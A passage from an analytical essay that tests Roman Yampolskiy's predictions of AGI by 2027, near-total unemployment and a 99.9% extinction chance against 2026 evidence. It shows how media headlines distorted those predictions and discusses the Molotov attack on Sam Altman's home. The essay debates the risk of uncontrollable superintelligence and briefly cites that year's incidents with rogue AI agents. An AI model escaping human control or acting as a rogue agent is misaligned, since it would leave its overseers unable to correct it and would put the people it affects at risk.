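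The two men reason in similar ways, though. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which is close to Yampolskiy's replacement worker. By May he was saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the other 10% and get far more done, which makes AI a tool again. In June he again warned of lasting job losses. Lichtenberg (2026) describes these shifts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. They suggest that even the head of a leading AI company has not decided whether AI will be a tool or a replacement.

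### Capability at the end of 2026

Yampolskiy's prediction of AGI by 2027 looks more plausible in December 2026 than it did when he made it. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticised AI companies' pursuit of such problems but accepted that AI can now solve major ones. Research mathematics is among the hardest desk work, so these results strongly support his view that work done on a computer is within AI's capabilities.

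They don't show that AI can do every desk job. Software can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, so thousands of agents can keep trying until one succeeds. No software can check a social worker's report or a negotiation with a supplier in the same way. A job also combines many tasks, and a system that excels at the hardest of them may fail at an easier one.

Forecasts of AGI have also become bolder. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. By his estimate, Yampolskiy's date is a respectable forecast, with about a one in three chance of being wrong. But Legg's definition leaves out physical work, which Yampolskiy's includes and which would have to be automated for unemployment to reach 99%.

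The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave their answers before most of these results. Their 14% for rapid progress might be higher today.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

So far there is little sign of the unemployment Yampolskiy forecast. In November 2026, US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*), but the unemployment rate still fell, to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force. A low unemployment rate alone therefore can't show whether the forecast is wrong.

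Labour force participation was 62.6% in January 2025, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) gives 61.8% for November 2026. The economists expected 61% by the start of 2030, so half of the predicted fall has happened in a little over a third of the time. That is somewhat faster than a steady decline, but an ageing population and near-zero net immigration also affect the labour force, so these figures cannot show that AI caused the difference.

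*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 0.12% of a labour force of roughly 167 million. The count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, but it includes cuts that companies blamed on AI and would have made anyway, which some economists suspect are common. Announced cuts for which employers cited AI fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

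Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, using a model meant to capture more than announced layoffs. To reach 99% unemployment by late 2030, the United States would have to lose more than three million jobs a month from now on, about 300 times as many. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that he never expected a steady decline, since the replacement worker doesn't exist yet, but then almost all of the large effect he predicts has to come in the next four years.

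In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that unemployment had not worsened, compared with other workers, among people whose jobs contain many tasks that users automate with Anthropic's model Claude. Those are the jobs where an effect should appear first. He also found no occupation in which Claude handled every task. Anthropic has an interest in calming fears about its product, though McCrory's conclusion did not fit well with its chief executive's warnings. His task data mostly show how people use Claude, so they are weaker evidence of what it could do. Still, they cast some doubt on the claim that models from 2025 could replace 60% of jobs.

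The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. McCrory found that hiring had softened for them in the most exposed jobs. Karger and colleagues cite research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. They also cite a Danish study that found similar declines but no strong link to employers' adoption of AI, so the cause is still in dispute. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman's Sarah Dong sees the effects spreading and wrote that they have "become increasingly visible in recent months".

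About 25% of US workplaces used AI by late 2026, counting any use in any part of the business. Adoption therefore lags well behind what the best systems can do, which supports the qualification Yampolskiy made about video phones. The present calm in the job market is also weak evidence about what will happen if employers catch up.

A recession may be a better test. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. If that pattern holds, job losses from AI could come suddenly after years of reassuring data. But Goldman projects that AI could displace about 9% of workers, a very serious shock that would still leave most people in work.

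## How the claims spread and the backlash that followed

The titles and headlines don't show that Yampolskiy himself did not state a probability of doom in any of the three interviews, or that he qualified his unemployment forecast in the same answer where he made it.

The first two hosts chose plain titles. The Lex Fridman Podcast used "Dangers of Superintelligent AI", and Rogan used the episode number and Yampolskiy's name. Bartlett promoted his episode much more sensationally. The Diary Of A CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) also had "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!" in its title, and its description began with "WARNING".

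### Five jobs that nobody listed

Yampolskiy never lists five jobs in the interview. The chapter on which jobs will still exist lasts less than three minutes in a ninety-minute episode, and in it he describes customers who will pay extra for a human. Nair (2025), in *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030*, reports Yampolskiy's two examples. A rich person such as Warren Buffett might keep a human accountant out of habit, and some people pay more for goods that are not mass-produced. Yampolskiy calls the second preference "almost a fetish". These examples are hardly a list of safe careers, since nearly all accountants would be out of work if only people like Buffett still wanted a human one.

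The show's description was worded slightly more cautiously than its title, saying that the five jobs "might be" the only ones left. It also said that superintelligence could trigger a global collapse by 2027, but Yampolskiy had given that date for AGI, which he is careful to distinguish from superintelligence.

"Proof" was also too strong a word for the simulation argument. The usual version is that if advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulated worlds, most minds live in one, so any given mind probably does too. The argument is only as strong as the premise that civilisations run that many simulations. The simulation took up about eleven and a half minutes of the interview, and Bitcoin less than two. Viewers who find the simulation idea silly now have an easy reason to dismiss everything else Yampolskiy said.

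At least one news outlet tried to supply the missing list. A section of an article on the Indian site Northeast Herald, titled "Five types of jobs that might survive", describes only four: makers of handmade goods, counsellors and therapists, people who regulate AI, and intermediaries who explain AI to those who can't manage it themselves. The total reaches five only if it includes the rich man's accountant mentioned earlier in the article.

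Northeast Herald bases its case for counsellors on Yampolskiy's remark that "you know better than anyone what it's like to be you". Nair reports that he also said this knowledge is mostly useless unless somebody else is interested in it. Yampolskiy was explaining how little people would have left to sell, but Northeast Herald turned the remark into career advice. It also takes a quotation about regulators out of context. "We're trying to get more time" is a reason to pass laws, and has nothing to do with who will have a job.

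### What the headlines kept

Reporters published stories on the day of the episode. Entrepreneur's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed* (Shibu, 2025) placed the predicted unemployment within the next five years. NDTV's headline, *AI To Eliminate 99% Of Jobs By 2030, Warns Top Expert*, omitted "could", though the article's first sentence included it.

Nair's headline for the British site LADbible was probably the most alarming, with its "terrifying warning to humanity". But Nair did report Yampolskiy's point about video phones, which Shibu, NDTV, Northeast Herald and Burleigh all left out. It came in the last paragraph, after the 99% figure, where many readers would never have reached it. Northeast Herald did mention a different reason for delay, that regulation might stretch a five-year disruption into decades.

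The reporters don't deserve all the blame, since any who wrote "99% unemployed" were repeating Yampolskiy's words. NDTV quotes him as saying that in five years "all the physical labour can also be automated". In his next sentence he said "So we're looking at a world" with levels of unemployment never seen before. He went from what machines will be able to do to what employers will have done, with only "so" to connect them. He also gave Shibu a reason to ignore the difference, saying it makes no sense to hire people when a $20 subscription can do the work.

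The 2030 date is harder to excuse. Shibu and NDTV both put the collapse of the labour market three years after AGI arrives, but neither quotes Yampolskiy giving that figure. They seem to have subtracted 2027 from 2030. His quoted words were that humanoid robots are "maybe 5 years behind". If he meant 2032, the later reading of that remark, most physical jobs would still exist in 2030. Northeast Herald implied a shorter gap, putting AGI "as early as 2027" and the devastation of employment "soon after", without giving a number of years.

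LADbible published another story from the interview, about Yampolskiy's prediction for 2045. One of LADbible's headlines was "Expert warns 'only five jobs' will remain unaffected by AI by 2030". The inner quotation marks make the producers' number look like his own words.

Champions Speakers, an agency that takes bookings for Yampolskiy's talks, says the episode drew over 17 million views in six months (by about early March 2026). The agency has an interest in a large number and doesn't break it down by platform. Views also include repeat plays and people who left after a minute. Still, the figure is plausible for this show, whose host, Steven Bartlett, has more than 13 million YouTube subscribers according to his World Economic Forum profile.

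### Repeats in 2026

The Diary Of A CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), released on 22 May, was a 37-minute clip from the interview. The new title replaced the mention of five jobs with the question "Will It Really Take All Jobs?", and the description referred to jobs that AI "might" replace. This wording was closer to what Yampolskiy had said than the original title was, but the clip came out more than eight months after the full interview, which had already reached most of its audience.

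The extinction figure, by contrast, became more prominent. On 26 June, VladTV published a new interview with Yampolskiy titled *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*. The description is milder and gives no probability. It says that superintelligence could emerge "within the coming decades", that AI may bring new opportunities, and that the change could be disruptive if governments fail to prepare. It also says that Yampolskiy wants a moratorium on some superintelligence research until adequate safeguards exist. He does want a halt, but he doesn't believe such safeguards are possible. A reader could wrongly conclude from the title that he had measured the risk to one decimal place, or from the description that he was a moderate who wanted better preparation.

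The number made news again in October, when IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reported that Yampolskiy had given it, with a limit of one century, on a recent podcast. The subheading said that other researchers give lower estimates. Yampolskiy may well have said this in 2026, but Altchek attributed the same figure and time limit to the Fridman interview in 2024. A reader in October had no way of telling that the warning was more than two years old.

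Not all of Yampolskiy's later appearances relied on a number. In November the Lithuanian news site 15min announced that he was coming to Vilnius. 15min's *Mokslininkai mus perspėja* ("Scientists are warning us") introduced him through a discussion on The Diary of a CEO. It reported that the participants were divided over whether people are building more useful tools or systems that they will eventually be unable to control. That distinction summarizes his position much better than 99.9% does, because his arguments about both jobs and extinction depend on it.

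Yampolskiy has also appeared with people who disagree with him. In *Roman Yampolskiy vs Emad Mostaque*, an INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast episode subtitled "I Was The Only Optimist", he and Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, argued about what AGI means, whether its arrival is inevitable, and whether anyone can control it. In *Ask Roman Yampolskiy a Question!*, Triggernometry invited viewers to send in questions about whether AI is a threat to humanity.

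### Does fame reward alarm?

Some suspect that people become famous for making forecasts like Yampolskiy's, while calmer experts never get invited. Later titles on Bartlett's show give this some support. The Diary Of A CEO's December 2025 interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, *Creator of AI* (2025), had "These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!" in its title, an even shorter deadline than Yampolskiy's.

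The following July the guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. The Diary Of A CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) quoted him in its title as giving AI a 70% chance of "going horribly wrong", but its description changed this to a 70% chance of human extinction. P(doom) figures often change meaning when people repeat them, though it is unusual for this to happen between a title and its description.

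However, the show treats sceptics the same way. The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), with the critic Ed Zitron, called AI "The World's Greatest SCAM" and warned that a crash could wipe out the entire economy. In May, The Diary Of CEO's *EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2026) had the investor Kevin O'Leary and the commentator Cenk Uygur debate whether AI will save the economy or destroy it, but its title already said that the economy "Is About To Collapse!" Alarm in general seems to be rewarded, even when a guest's claim is that AI will fail.

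This is weak evidence about whether Yampolskiy is sincere. He had reached his conclusion by March 2021, years before these audiences existed, so fame can't have caused it. He also differs from the company executives whose warnings Gizmodo has described as partly a sales tactic. An executive who says a product might end the world is also saying that it is very powerful. Yampolskiy has no such product to sell, and he wants the companies to stop.

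Yampolskiy has books and talks to sell, and Champions Speakers promotes him with the interview's "five jobs" title and its view count. He therefore benefits from a promise in the title that he never made in the interview. Fame probably affects which of his claims get repeated. The claim he can defend best is that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, but the 99.9% figure makes a better headline.

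Critics simplify as well. On 8 October 2026, six days after the IBTimes UK article, the magazine Quillette published *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), an interview about what that year's incidents with rogue AI agents had and hadn't shown, and where the real risks lie. "Doomers" covers both people who put the risk at 10% and people who put it at 99.9%, and an argument that refutes the higher estimate may not refute the lower one.

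### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The dispute became much more serious in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say then went to OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. He was allegedly carrying a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Two days later, a shooting was reported near the house, and police released the first suspects while they continued investigating.

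Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, blamed the way people talk about AI. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he told the San Francisco Standard, and added that putting such ideas out has consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reports that Lehane divides people into those who think AI will bring a life of abundance and leisure and doomers, who have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Yampolskiy fits neither group well. He expects great benefits from narrow AI, and his pessimism is mainly about whether software can be made safe.

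Wes Martin made the same accusation more forcefully in RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, arguing that the apocalyptic framing of AI risk had itself become dangerous. He quoted Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, who asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. As evidence, Martin said the suspect had become a "crusader" after reading critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. The suspect had also joined the PauseAI group's chat server in 2024, where he posted 34 messages, and later asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether "speaking about violence" would get him banned.

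None of these accounts connects the suspect with Yampolskiy. The writers they name are Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei. The suspect was already active in PauseAI's chat the year before the Rogan and Bartlett interviews. Neither Lehane nor Martin offers evidence that would justify blaming Yampolskiy for this attack.

The Amodei connection also fits poorly with the theory that doom rhetoric was the cause. According to Martin, the suspect's manifesto took the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the date 2026 from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good that AI could do. Someone who already fears AI can take an optimist's forecast of its power as confirmation, so softer language from pessimists would have changed only part of what the suspect was reading. Martin says that Amodei bears no responsibility.

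Gizmodo replied to Lehane that the AI companies had used frightening language first. In 2015 Altman said AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", with some great companies along the way. He later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us" and signed a letter about the risk of extinction. Gizmodo argued that if people should take those statements seriously, they are bound to ask what they can do about the danger, and if they shouldn't, Altman was not being serious. The criticism is fair and makes OpenAI a poor messenger, but it doesn't show that Lehane was wrong, because if frightening language does push a few people towards violence, it does so whoever uses it.

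It is difficult to establish whether apocalyptic rhetoric about AI contributes to violence. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the best case for a link in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). Abrams argues that people who think the end is near will accept more risk and set aside ordinary moral rules. The paper's examples include the Islamic State and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it.

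Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. If children share their parents' views, that is well over 100 million people. Almost none of them attack anyone, so the belief alone predicts very little. But even an extremely rare effect can matter if the audience is large enough. If a message moved one listener in five million to violence, an audience of 17 million would produce about three attackers. No study could detect an effect that small, so neither side can settle the matter with data.

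Abrams asks people to describe the risks with "facts and not fear", not to hide them. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence fits that standard, because it is about the state of research and others can check it. His 99.9% chance of extinction is not a fact in the same sense, and it is the claim most likely to convince a desperate person that they have nothing left to lose.

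Yampolskiy has backed protest only if people do it "peacefully and legally". His other arguments also weigh against violence. He told Rogan that investors would replace a chief executive who refused to continue. They would presumably also replace one who had been killed. He also hopes the heads of the labs will reach an agreement, which requires them to talk to their critics, and they are less likely to do that while people are throwing firebombs at their houses.
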